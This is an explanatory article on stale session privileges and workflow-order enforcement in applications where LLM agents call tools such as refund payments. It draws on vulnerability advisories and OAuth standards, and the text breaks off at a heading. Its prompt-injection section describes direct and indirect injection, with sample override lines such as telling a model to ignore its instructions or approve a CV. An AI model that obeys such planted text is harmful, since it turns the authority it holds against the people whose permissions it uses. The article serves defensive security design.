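# Session privilege revocation and workflow-state enforcement in applications with LLM agents

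## Sessions, permissions, workflows and the agents that act through them

Session privilege revocation means withdrawing a permission from someone who is already logged in to an application. Workflow-state enforcement means refusing to run a step of a process until the required earlier steps are complete. Both are problems in access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data, and both are older than the web. They matter more now that companies let language models in their applications trigger actions such as changing a customer's address or issuing a refund.

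When privilege revocation fails, the user holds a stale privilege, which is a permission that the application still honours after it has been withdrawn in the authoritative record. When workflow enforcement fails, the application runs an out-of-order step, such as sending a payment before anyone has given the required approval. Programmers made both mistakes long before language models existed, but the models add a new way to exploit them. Someone with no account in the application can write text that, when the model reads it, triggers an action the application should have refused.

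### From login to effect

Maya, a support lead at a retailer, has a refund assistant, a chat window in the company's support application that runs on a language model. Company policy requires four steps for every refund, in this order: somebody requests it, somebody verifies the claim, a second person approves it, and the company pays. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to pay a refund that has been through the first three steps.

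Maya logged in before any of this. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to certain information. Maya's password, perhaps with a code from her phone, only authenticates her.

So that Maya doesn't have to log in again at every click, the application gives her browser a token, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request. The application treats any request that carries the token as coming from her, and her session is the period during which it does this. Some tokens are random strings that point to a record on the server. Others contain digitally signed facts about the user, including her role. This difference matters a good deal for revocation.

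Maya's permissions come from her role, which is a named set of permissions. The company's records list her as a support lead, and support leads may read customer messages and pay approved refunds. When a request to pay a refund arrives, the application uses the token to identify whose request it is, then checks whether that person's role includes the required permission. The place in the software where the application allows or refuses an action is called an enforcement point. There, the application should also check the workflow state, which is its record of which steps are complete, for which refund, and who completed them. If both checks succeed, the application marks the refund as paid in the database and instructs the bank to pay it. Correcting Maya's role after the money has been sent does not reverse the payment.

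The model sits between Maya's typing and those checks. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) places it between the screens the user sees and the services behind them. The model interprets the request, selects a tool and fills in its parameters. Databases, file handlers and other conventional components then carry out the operation.

In practice this is a loop, which the US standards institute, NIST (2025), outlines in its guide to attacks on machine-learning systems. The program around the model sends it a block of text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), Maya's message and a list of available tools. If the text the model returns has the agreed form, the program treats it as a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Maya's case, the call names the function that pays refunds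 and includes her refund number. The program runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which may request another tool or write Maya a reply. An agent is a language model placed in a program that carries out the actions the model requests.

The model never accesses the database directly. It produces text, and ordinary code determines what happens next. This is the main reason to think both flaws can be fixed, since code can check a role or an approval the same way regardless of what the model writes. A line in the system prompt telling the model never to pay an unapproved refund is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may not follow it.

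Nor is the list of tools a list of permissions, though developers can easily treat it as one. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, keep the two apart: the tools on offer show what an agent can invoke, while authorization governs what it may do. They also hold that a permission valid at one boundary does not carry over to the next. An agent with access to a document need not have authority to transmit it, so an assistant that reads a record, passes it to an outside service for processing and then mails out the result needs a separate decision each time. Approvals are narrower still. The approval in Maya's process is a recorded decision by an authorised person that permits one specified action, this refund and no other. (Zhou and Zhang use the word a little more broadly, to include a confirmation that widens what the agent may do.)

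Applications also differ in the identity under which the tool runs. Some use Maya's own token. Others give the assistant a service account with enough permissions to serve the whole team. The database then receives the same credentials no matter who is typing, and Maya's role doesn't affect whether a request is allowed unless the application's code passes on her identity and checks it.

### Prompt injection

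Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. It traces the problem to developers combining their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's answer as though a firm boundary separated the two. David C thinks current models have no such boundary.

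In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user. NIST gives a sample system prompt that tells the model to act as a financial assistant and to be gracious and concise. If a user tells the model to ignore those instructions and answer in limericks, and it does, the user has carried out a direct prompt injection. The result is harmless, but the user's instructions have overridden the developer's.

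In an indirect injection, the attacker alters something the model will read later, such as a web page or a document, and never talks to the system directly. David C's example is a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does. Indirect injection matters more for permissions than direct injection because the person who wrote the text is not the person whose permissions the agent uses.

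David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never executes the data. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts how it continues, with no underlying mechanism to separate the two. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or labelling the data as such, makes a successful injection less likely. David C doubts that anything will reduce the likelihood to zero, and advises wariness of any product whose makers claim to stop prompt injection outright.

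How much weight to give the problem is partly a matter of judgement. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose ranked lists of risks many developers use, published its third list for language-model applications in August 2026, and practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on research into thousands of real-world AI security incidents. Both statements can be true if most of those incidents began in some other way, but in that case practitioners ranked prompt injection first more because of what they expect than because of what they have counted so far.

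### The confused deputy

Injection explains how a stranger's words get into the agent, and the older idea of the confused deputy explains why those words have power. A confused deputy is a program that someone steers into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. The standard account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he called "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

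Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in the same directory, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files there. The billing records were in that directory too. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

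Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and it became wrong when someone else gave the compiler its licence. Having the compiler reject certain file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write.

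Tymshare first patched the system with a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as unforgeable tickets that each name an object and prove the holder's right to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the program a ticket for the output file instead of a file name. A user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it to give.

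An agent with a service account is much like the compiler, because it uses the company's authority to act on text written by several people, some of them customers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that the classical remedy only partly works for them. Engineers could fix the compiler, but no fix fully prevents untrusted text from manipulating a model that reads it. He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and suggests that designers estimate the damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

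He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A customer may ask for a refund but may not issue one, so Maya's assistant would lose the payment tool as soon as it opened a customer's message. That would be safe but would remove much of the reason for having the assistant. A less drastic option is to keep the tool and have the code behind it check every call.

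This only works if the injection and the missing check are separate faults, and two recent works support treating them that way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian find that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that already accepted input too readily, rather than creating the underlying vulnerability itself. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's 2025 list of risks to older classes of weakness. It puts prompt injection under instruction injection and confused-deputy attacks, and it puts excessive agency, meaning unsafe or unauthorised autonomy, under unauthorised action. One of the catalogue entries it cites for excessive agency is CWE-862, missing authorization, which a development team can fix without having solved prompt injection.

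### Complete mediation

Such repairs follow the principle of complete mediation, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering and reusing the result of a check. If a system does reuse results, they wrote, it must systematically update them when a person's authority changes.

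They knew the condition was awkward to meet. Suppose the owner of a file revokes a user's access while the user has the file open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the contents are sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt legitimate work.

A session can hold such a remembered answer. At login the application looks up what Maya may do, and it may then rely on that answer for as long as her token lasts. The first flaw breaks complete mediation over time, because the original check was correct but the application did not update the session's copy when the record later changed.

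The second flaw can remain even when the permission check is up to date. Suppose the code consults the authoritative record at the moment of payment, finds that Maya may pay refunds, and pays without checking that a second person has approved the refund. It has checked Maya's permission but not whether the required earlier step took place. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, explains why the approval is required. A lock that needs two keys, held by different people, stays secure when one of them is deceived. Without the approval check, the refund depends only on Maya's permission, which is used by an agent that reads strangers' messages and could be deceived by them.

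Zhou and Zhang think agents make complete mediation harder to achieve because their actions are not specified in advance. In a conventional distributed system, programmers fix in code which component calls which. An agent decides what to do at run time, based on text that mixes instructions with outside material, and one action may affect several tools and services. This makes it harder to identify every access that needs a check. Zhou and Zhang also warn that a valid credential does not establish that an action is still authorised. Someone may have since revoked the grant, or an earlier attempt may already have completed the same purchase, and the credential would look the same in either case.

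### Maya's morning

In the refund assistant example, the application issues Maya a 60-minute token at 9:45. At 10:00 her employer moves her to a role that lets her view refunds but not change them. She stays logged in with the assistant open. A refund must still go through request, verification, approval by a second person and payment, in that order.

At 10:20 the assistant reads a customer's message containing planted instructions meant for the model rather than Maya. If the model follows them and requests a payment, whether the payment goes through depends on which records the application checks before it runs the tool.

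## Sessions that keep old permissions

At 10:20 the company's user database lists Maya in a role that can view refunds but not pay them. The application may also still have an entry from her 9:45 login that lists her as a support lead. The code behind the payment tool rejects the agent's call if it reads the database, but if it reads the older entry, Maya passes the permission check, even though her employer removed her permission to pay refunds twenty minutes earlier.

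### What makes a privilege stale

The database is the authoritative record of permissions, and the company edits it to change what somebody may do. A privilege is stale when the company has withdrawn it in the database but the enforcement point still consults a copy made before the withdrawal.

Let R(t) be the set of permissions that the authoritative record gives Maya at time t, and C(t) the set that the enforcement point finds in its copy. If the copy was accurate when the application made it, her stale privileges at time t are the permissions in C(t) that are not in R(t). She has none at 9:50 and one at 10:20, the permission to pay refunds.

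The opposite mismatch can also occur. If Maya's employer had promoted her at 10:00, R would contain permissions that C lacked, and the application would block actions she was entitled to take. She would complain, or log out and in again. Hardly anyone complains about keeping a permission they should have lost, so stale privileges probably persist longer in working software than missing ones.

A session has a stale privilege only if the enforcement point relies on an old copy of the user's permissions. Suppose the program around the model built its tool list at 9:45 from Maya's role at the time. At 10:20 the outdated list still includes the payment tool, and the model may well call it. If the tool's code rereads the database and rejects the call, the tool returns an error and Maya has no stale privilege.

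### Problems that look similar

Sometimes the authoritative record itself grants too much. If nobody had changed Maya's role, both the record and the copy would allow her to pay refunds, so rereading the record would not remove the permission. This is excessive permission, which can be mistaken for stale permission. Open WebUI's *authentication access*, part of the manual for a self-hosted platform for working with language models, describes permissions as additive, meaning that users start with their role's defaults and group membership can only add to them. If an administrator lowers a user's role but leaves the user in a group with broad permissions, the user keeps the permissions that the group grants.

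*GHSA-x5vx-c2c8-m3w9* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a different fault, in which n8n omitted a permission check (CVE-2026-65015). n8n automates work by linking steps called nodes, and it lets users chat with agents that can run some of those nodes as tools. A user with the read-only Project Viewer role could have an agent run nodes with the project's stored credentials. n8n checked that the viewer was allowed to use the agent, but not whether the viewer was allowed to run nodes or use those credentials. The developers fixed this in versions 2.29.8 and 2.30.1.

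In n8n, a Project Viewer had never held the permission, so no copy of it had gone out of date. This suggests a quick way to tell a missing check from a stale privilege. If the application also lets through someone who never had the permission, the check is missing. If it lets through only people who used to have it, the privilege is probably stale.

The test is useful because a flaw's description can suggest the wrong cause. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Open-Webui package* (2026) includes a flaw that let users keep generating images through the chat after their image-generation permission had been revoked. The chat code accepted the list of features that the browser sent without checking the permission, although the direct image routes did enforce it. A user who had never held the permission could have done the same, so the flaw was not a stale privilege.

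A thief who steals Maya's session token gets the permissions in her record. Those permissions are correct for Maya, so rereading her role more often would not stop him.

A session can also last too long. CIRCL's *CWE-613* (2007), a page where Luxembourg's incident-response centre lists vulnerabilities of one category, includes a November 2026 record for ToolJet, a platform for building business applications. ToolJet's developers had set the code to ignore the expiry date on login tokens, and the cookies that carried them lasted two years. Anyone with a leaked token could keep using the account. Nobody's permissions had changed in this case, but long sessions make stale privileges worse because an old copy of a role has more time to become wrong.

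### Where the old copy comes from

The simplest cause is that the application copies the user's role into the session at login. The server's entry for Maya's session then keeps the role "support lead" until she logs out. Stork, a dashboard without AI for managing network servers, behaved this way. According to *The role change doesn't affect the current user session*, a bug report from Stork's maker, ISC, a user's old permissions remain valid until logout after a role change. A developer noticed the problem during routine checks of version 1.9.0.

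Mendix, a Siemens platform for building business software, had a closely related flaw. According to the record that CIRCL reproduces, Mendix checked at sign-in whether an account was active, but not on later requests. If an administrator deactivated an account during a session, the user could keep using the application for as long as their browser or other client kept the session alive.

The second cause is a role stored in a self-contained signed token, often a JSON Web Token (JWT). When a request includes the token, the server verifies the signature and reads the role without querying the database. A valid signature proves that the server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are still true. If Maya's 60-minute token contains her role and the payment code trusts it, the code treats her as a support lead until the token expires at 10:45.

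Ever Gauzy, an open-source system for running a business, had this flaw until version 111.42.10. According to CIRCL's copy of the record, its role check read the role from the token and ignored the current one in the database, so a demoted administrator kept the old powers for up to 24 hours by default. Those powers included deleting a tenant, a customer organisation's whole space in the system. *CVE-2025-12317* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a similar problem in software from WSO2 that other companies use to manage logins. When an administrator removed a user's internal roles, the software did not invalidate tokens it had already issued, so the user kept the old access until those tokens expired.

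Long-lived connections are the third cause. The server checks each ordinary web request separately. Chat windows and shared documents often use a connection that stays open instead, so that the server can send updates as they happen. Developers check the user's identity and role when the connection opens, but may never check them again. The connection can outlast the token that opened it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had a variant of this problem before version 2026.4.8. Its operators could replace the shared token that gave access to the gateway, but connections opened with the old token stayed open, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

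An outdated copy of a user's permissions can also be stored outside the session. Mattermost, a workplace chat system, stored a separate flag for people who administered its project boards. When an administrator demoted one of these people to guest, the flag did not change, and according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-10527*, they could still perform administrators' operations on the boards. Logging out would not have helped, because the flag was in permanent storage.

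### Open WebUI's live connections

The best documented case of the third cause is CVE-2026-44553, in Open WebUI. The flaw is in a feature that lets several people edit a note at once, and it does not involve a language model.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2697* (2026) reproduces the relevant code. When a user's browser opened a live connection, the server verified the user's JWT, fetched the user's record from the database and copied parts of it, including the role, into an in-memory table called the session pool. The copied data was correct and current at that point.

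Every few seconds, the browser then sent a heartbeat, a short message to show that it was still there. Each time, the server wrote the user's entry back into the pool with a new "last seen" time and everything else unchanged, including the old role. The old role could therefore persist for as long as the heartbeats continued.

The server relied on the role in the pool both when a user joined a shared note and when a user saved changes to it. It refused a request to join if the user was not an administrator and also had no access to that particular note. Programmers write such conditions so that administrators can open anything. But because a demoted administrator's role in the pool was still "administrator", the server never ran the access check that would have refused them. They could therefore read any user's notes, receive live updates to them and overwrite them.

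When an administrator demoted a user, the application updated the database but left the pool unchanged. Deleting the account didn't affect the connection either.

Ordinary web requests were safe because the function that identified the user fetched the user's record from the database on every request. This made the flaw harder to notice, since an administrator who demoted a colleague and then checked the normal pages would have seen the demotion work. OSV's advisory warns of a false sense of security for this reason.

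The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0. They could have done this either by rechecking the role in the two document functions or by clearing the pool when the role changed. The product's later history suggests that they cleared the pool.

### The second route to a demotion

In September 2026 a second vulnerability, CVE-2026-87014, was found in the same place. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87014* (2026), it affected versions from 0.9.0, the release with the first fix, until 0.11.1. An administrator who lost the role through single sign-on could go on reading and editing everyone's notes until their open connection closed.

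Single sign-on lets employees use one company login for many applications. A central service, the identity provider, confirms who they are and can also tell each application what role they have. Open WebUI accepted roles in two ways. A server in front of the application could pass the role in a header, a line of data attached to each request, or the application could use OAuth, a login standard, and translate the provider's role names into its own. Both methods updated the role in the database but, according to GitLab's summary, not the role cached on the connection. Version 0.11.1 fixed this.

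Developers had repaired some of the paths that changed a role but missed two others. These omissions mattered for a large company because its administrators usually remove people's access in the central directory and may never open the application's own user page. The database, the pool and the document functions had no new faults.

The severity scores for the two flaws use the same ten-point scale and differ in only one component, the privileges an attacker needs beforehand. These are rated "low" in the first record, which gives a score of 8.1, and "high" in the second, which gives 6.5. Either rating is defensible, because a stale privilege leaves the attacker listed as an ordinary user in the database but as an administrator in the pool.

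Invalidation means discarding a stored copy of a user's permissions so that the application has to look them up again. An application that relies on invalidation must discard every copy whenever any code path changes a role. If four code paths can change a role and three places keep a copy, twelve combinations have to work. A developer who adds a fifth path has to handle three more, and will see no error if they miss one.

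Other products have missed single combinations of this kind. Budibase, a platform for building internal applications, cached user records for up to an hour. Removing a role through its public API changed the database but did not clear the cache, so the user kept the role until the cache entry expired, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46424* (2026). The developers fixed this in version 3.38.2.

MISP, a system for sharing information about security threats, compared timestamps instead. Whenever a user's record had a new modification time, the application reloaded that user's permissions in all open sessions. The web pages updated the timestamp, but the command-line tool for administrators did not, so open sessions kept their old permissions after a change made with the tool. According to CIRCL's copy of the record, the fix added the timestamp to the fields that the tool saves when it edits or disables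 a user, along with three tests. The patch covers only those two operations, and it is unclear from the record whether other commands have the same gap.

In Kestra, a system for scheduling automated work, each web server kept its own list of passwords it had already verified. After an administrator replaced a password, other servers could still accept the old one. Someone with the old password could then overwrite the new credentials and lock the administrator out.

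Open WebUI had shown the same pattern elsewhere. It makes the first person to register an administrator, and in an earlier flaw, two registrations at almost the same moment could break this rule. The developers fixed the ordinary sign-up page and explained the fix in a code comment, but Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45675* records that they had not fixed registration through company logins. In another case on GitLab's list, the application recorded the tokens it revoked at sign-out. It checked that record for ordinary web requests, but for live connections it checked only the token's signature and expiry date.

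Open WebUI publishes its flaws in unusual detail, which makes it look worse than projects that disclose less. It would be unfair to conclude from this record that its team is unusually careless.

### How the catalogues classify it

Stale privileges are usually labelled CWE-613, CWE-863 or both. Each CWE number identifies a kind of mistake in a list maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. CWE numbers are easily confused with CVE numbers, which identify individual vulnerabilities in specific products.

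CVE-2026-44553 fits two CWE descriptions, which lead to different repairs. CWE-613, insufficient session expiration, covers sessions that continue after they should have ended. The corresponding repair is to end the connection when an administrator loses the role. MITRE's *CWE-863*, incorrect authorization, covers software that performs an authorization check but does not perform it correctly. In that case, the repair is to make the document functions check the user's current role.

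The CVE record for the Open WebUI flaw, as reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-44553* (2026), lists only CWE-613. GitHub's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-45m8-cpm2-3v65* (2026), also lists CWE-863 and CWE-384 (session fixation). In session fixation, an attacker gets a victim to log in under a session identifier that the attacker already knows, which does not happen in this flaw.

MITRE's example for CWE-863 fits more than one category. A medical records program looks up a user's role once, stores it in a browser cookie for two hours, and afterwards uses whatever role the cookie contains. MITRE points out that an attacker can write "Reader" into the cookie. The entry doesn't mention a second fault: a genuine reader who loses the role during those two hours keeps their access, because the program looks the role up again only when the cookie is missing. Signing the cookie would stop the forgery but not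 fix the second fault, so the cookie would then be much like Ever Gauzy's token.

CWE-863 doesn't separate a stale privilege from a missing check either. GitHub also assigned CWE-863 to n8n's flaw, presumably because the program did check a permission, but the wrong one. Searching the catalogue for stale privileges by that number will therefore also return many other flaws.

CWE-613 is also deprecated, so nobody may now assign it to new vulnerabilities. MITRE made the change in version 5.0 of the list, which its *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October. MITRE's *CWE-613* gives lack of clarity as the reason. The entry began as advice to keep sessions short by ending them after a period of inactivity or a fixed time. People then applied it to sessions that survived a logout, which is a different mistake, and apparently to session fixation as well.

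MITRE's *User Session Errors* grouping contains the replacements. CWE-1463 covers timeouts that are too long, which would suit ToolJet. CWE-1464 covers improper session invalidation, with narrower entries for sessions that survive a logout (CWE-1465) or a change of login credentials (CWE-1466). None of the names refers to a change of role. A demoted user has neither logged out nor changed a password, so for now a stale role in a session probably belongs under the general CWE-1464. The grouping also includes CWE-841, for software that fails to enforce the order of a workflow, so both flaws in Maya's refund assistant fall within the same grouping.

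The records for ToolJet, Ever Gauzy, Mendix, MISP and Kestra, which all appeared in the last ten days of November 2026, still use the deprecated number. CIRCL counts 1,214 vulnerabilities under it.

CWE-638, which the records above don't use, is the entry that most closely matches the definition of a stale privilege. It covers software that fails to check access every time someone uses a resource, which can cause problems if that person's rights change. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires this check. Mondoo's *CWE-638*, a security company's copy of the entry, recommends invalidating cached privileges whenever roles, policies or permissions change, and avoiding caching access decisions as far as possible.

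### Hard cases

A deleted user has no entry in the authoritative record, so R(t) in the notation above is empty and everything left in the copy is stale. The practical danger is code that falls back on the copy when it finds no record of the user, so a missing record has to count as a refusal.

Bans and deactivations are harder to enforce. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GQ8G77M4* reports a flaw that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in the login service of Supabase, a platform that provides databases and user accounts for other applications. On every request, the service fetched the user's record from the database, including the end date of any ban, but didn't check that date. It enforced bans only when it issued or renewed credentials, so a banned user's existing token kept working until it expired.

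The service had the current ban record in memory but did not check it, so the repair is to add the check. Rereading the database more often would achieve nothing. The flaw helped only users who were already logged in when an administrator banned them, since anyone banned before logging in would never have got a token. The token can be described as an outdated copy of the decision to let the user into the service, but it seems more useful to call the flaw a missing check with the effect of a stale privilege, because developers then know what to change.

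Ever Gauzy had a similar fault with accounts that an administrator had deactivated. Its developers fixed this in version 111.44.3, after the fix for demoted users. The code fetched the user's record without checking that the account was active. If the token named an organisation, the code checked that the user's membership in that organisation was active, but still didn't check the account itself.

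Before version 3.0.10 of Flowise, a visual tool for building applications on language models, changing a password left the user's other sessions logged in, according to OSV's *GHSA-x7rp-qj2h-ghgw* (2025). Whether those sessions had a stale privilege depends on who holds the permission. If the user holds it, the definition seems not to apply, because the user's role did not change and R and C agree. But people often change a password because they suspect that somebody else has it, and they want to withdraw the right of earlier logins to act as them. If each session holds that right separately, the password change withdraws it from the other sessions, and any that continue have a stale privilege. OpenClaw's replaced gateway token fits the same reading.

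Temporary promotions can leave a session with outdated permissions in two ways. Suppose Maya covers for a manager from noon to one o'clock, and the database lists her as "manager until 13:00". Her permission lapses at 13:00 although nobody has edited anything. An application that discards a session's copy of a role only when somebody changes the role will miss this, so the copy has to include the end time. Suppose instead that an administrator promotes her at noon and demotes her by hand an hour later. Her old session may not show the new role, so she logs out and in again to get it. The new session then holds a copy of the manager role that goes out of date when she is demoted.

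The last case is a role that changes halfway through a tool call. For example, Maya's assistant makes one call to send an apology to 500 customers, and her employer withdraws the permission after 200 messages. The check at the start was correct, but the program relies on its result for the other 300 messages, so Maya has a stale privilege until the call ends. Complete mediation requires a permission check for every access, and each message is a separate access, even when the model sends them all in one call.

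A single payment is easier. The code can lock Maya's role record, read it and mark the refund as paid in one database transaction, a group of operations that the database carries out as a unit. The payment then fails if Maya has already been demoted, and is legitimate if it comes before the demotion. Without the lock, she could be demoted between the check and the payment. That gap usually lasts milliseconds, but it can be much longer if the tool waits on a slow outside service in between.

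### What the OWASP standard requires

OWASP, which publishes the ranked list of language-model risks, also maintains the Application Security Verification Standard, a set of requirements for testing applications. Under requirement 8.3.2 in the authorization chapter of version 5.0, OWASP's *V8*, an application must immediately apply any change to a value on which authorization decisions depend.

The requirement allows an exception where that is impossible, for instance because the application relies on self-contained tokens. The application must then raise an alert when somebody does something they are no longer authorised to do, and reverse the action. Earlier drafts were looser, and one suggestion in the GitHub discussion was for updates in real time "or as quickly as possible", with monitoring to detect and block unauthorised actions if the updates took more than a few minutes.

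The exception suits some applications much better than others because not every action can be fully reversed. An application can restore a note that a demoted administrator has overwritten if it kept the earlier version. According to the standard, however, reversal does nothing about leaked information, such as what the administrator learned by reading the note. Maya's refund falls between these cases because, once the bank has sent the money, the retailer may have to ask the customer to return it.

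## How a withdrawn permission can be made to take effect

The staleness window is the time between when a permission is withdrawn and when it stops working. If an application trusts Maya's token, she can still pay refunds for 45 minutes after her demotion at 10:00. The window ends only when every enforcement point has stopped accepting the permission, so it is still 45 minutes if the web pages block Maya at once but the payment tool accepts her token until 10:45.

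### Looking up the role again

The most direct remedy is for the payment code to take only Maya's identity from the token and read her current role from the database on every call. At 10:20 it finds the view-only role and refuses the call. In its developer guide's checklist, OWASP recommends this kind of authorization check on every request, based only on trusted system objects and preferably in one component for the whole site.

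The staleness window shrinks to the gap between reading the role and making the payment. It can be a little longer in a busy application that spreads its reads over several copies of the database, because a copy may lag behind the original. This check adds one database read to each call.

If the role is held by a separate login service, the payment code can query that service instead. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines the standard way to do this. The application sends the token to the service that issued it, which replies whether the token is active. The reply may also list the token's owner, permissions and expiry time. An issuer that cannot determine a token's state should report it as inactive.

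"Active" generally means that the issuer created the token, nobody has revoked it, and it has not expired. Demoting Maya does not necessarily change any of this. Unless the issuer revokes her token when her role changes, or recalculates her permissions for each reply, the payment code will receive "active" at 10:20 and may well pay.

Introspection also adds a network round trip to each call. Richer lets applications cache the replies to reduce traffic, but warns that a revoked token can keep working as long as the application relies on a cached reply. Highly sensitive systems can turn caching off. Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, doesn't offer introspection. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post from the security company ERNW, Microsoft considers a round trip for every call too much overhead at its scale.

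### Letting tokens run out

Short-lived tokens avoid the round trip. The issuer gives Maya's browser an access token that lasts five minutes and a refresh token, which the browser exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The payment code checks only the signature and the expiry time. The issuer reads her current role at each exchange, so the old role survives for five minutes at most. (An issuer that copied the role from the old token into the new one would defeat the purpose.)

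Five-minute tokens must be renewed twelve times an hour for each user instead of once. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes than its one-hour default and gave up on them because they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating the risk. Microsoft warns that with one-hour tokens, Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to react to the deletion of a user's account. But Microsoft has to support many kinds of client program, and a retailer that controls both the client and the server of its refund assistant might have no trouble with five-minute tokens.

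### Cancelling tokens and sessions

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised a request for cancelling a single token. The program that holds the token sends the request to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. Invalidation should be immediate, though it may reach some of the issuer's servers later than others. If the issuer is unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

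The standard suits a user who logs out or uninstalls an application. It suits a demotion less well, because Maya's employer doesn't have her token and an attacker exploiting her session won't ask to cancel it. To fill this gap, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, lets a security tool or an identity provider ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login.

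Both requests go to the issuer, which may not be the system that handles the payment. Code that relies on self-contained tokens never contacts the issuer, so a revoked token works until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge this and leave developers to arrange some other communication between the issuer and that code. Their standard requires issuers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. In Entra, according to Insinuator, an attacker's access token may still work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. A draft standard for a public list of revoked tokens, which applications could poll, expired without adoption.

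An application that keeps its sessions on its own server can delete Maya's session when her role changes. Her next request fails, and she logs in again with the new role. Her old permissions last only until the deletion finishes. However, she may lose unfinished work. Every code path that changes a role also has to trigger the deletion, as Open WebUI's developers found after their first fix.

Products also differ in what they treat as a change. According to Okta's help page "Automatic Session Termination on Privilege Change", its Privileged Access product ends a user's existing session when that user starts a new session with different permissions. Going by that description, the feature is narrower than the page's title suggests, because a demoted user who never opens a new session would not trigger the termination.

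### Notifying other services

Where a company uses single sign-on, ending Maya's session in one application doesn't end her sessions in the others. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard signed messages that the identity provider sends to applications when something about a user changes. Each application that receives one can restrict or end that user's session.

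Two of the message types fit a demotion. One reports that a session has been revoked. The other, token-claims-change, gives the new value of a fact stored in a token, and the specification's first example is a change of role. If the identity provider sent that message about Maya at 10:00, the refund application could correct her role without logging her out.

The window is then the time the message takes to arrive and take effect. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes delivery as asynchronous, meaning that the sender makes the change without waiting for every application to act on it. An application can have the messages pushed to it or poll for them, and polling adds its own interval to the delay.

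Products may not exchange the role message, token-claims-change. The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out what products need in order to work together, but doesn't cover that message. It covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in whether a device complies with company policy, and a product has to support only one of the three. Two products could therefore both conform to the profile and never pass on a demotion. A company could work around this by sending the session-revoked message after every demotion, provided both products support it.

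In its implementation, Microsoft aims for near real time but warns that a message may take up to 15 minutes. ERNW's testers triggered each documented event three times at each of four services and tried a token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams refused most tokens within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset, and the delay at Microsoft Graph ranged from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three runs are too few for precise figures, as Insinuator says, but enough to show that the delay varies a lot.

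Only the network location rules took effect immediately in every run. The receiving service holds its own copy of those rules and checks each request against them, so it doesn't need to wait for a message.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW found support for event-based revocation in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect, and even there the client program has to request it. Microsoft's list of events doesn't include removing a role. Changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, and Microsoft advises administrators who need them to take effect sooner to revoke the user's sessions manually. Microsoft lets tokens in sessions that use event-based revocation last up to 28 hours, on the assumption that events will end access when necessary. That is reasonable for disabled accounts, since disabling an account produces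 an event, but it works poorly for demotions that don't produce one.

### When the authority cannot be reached

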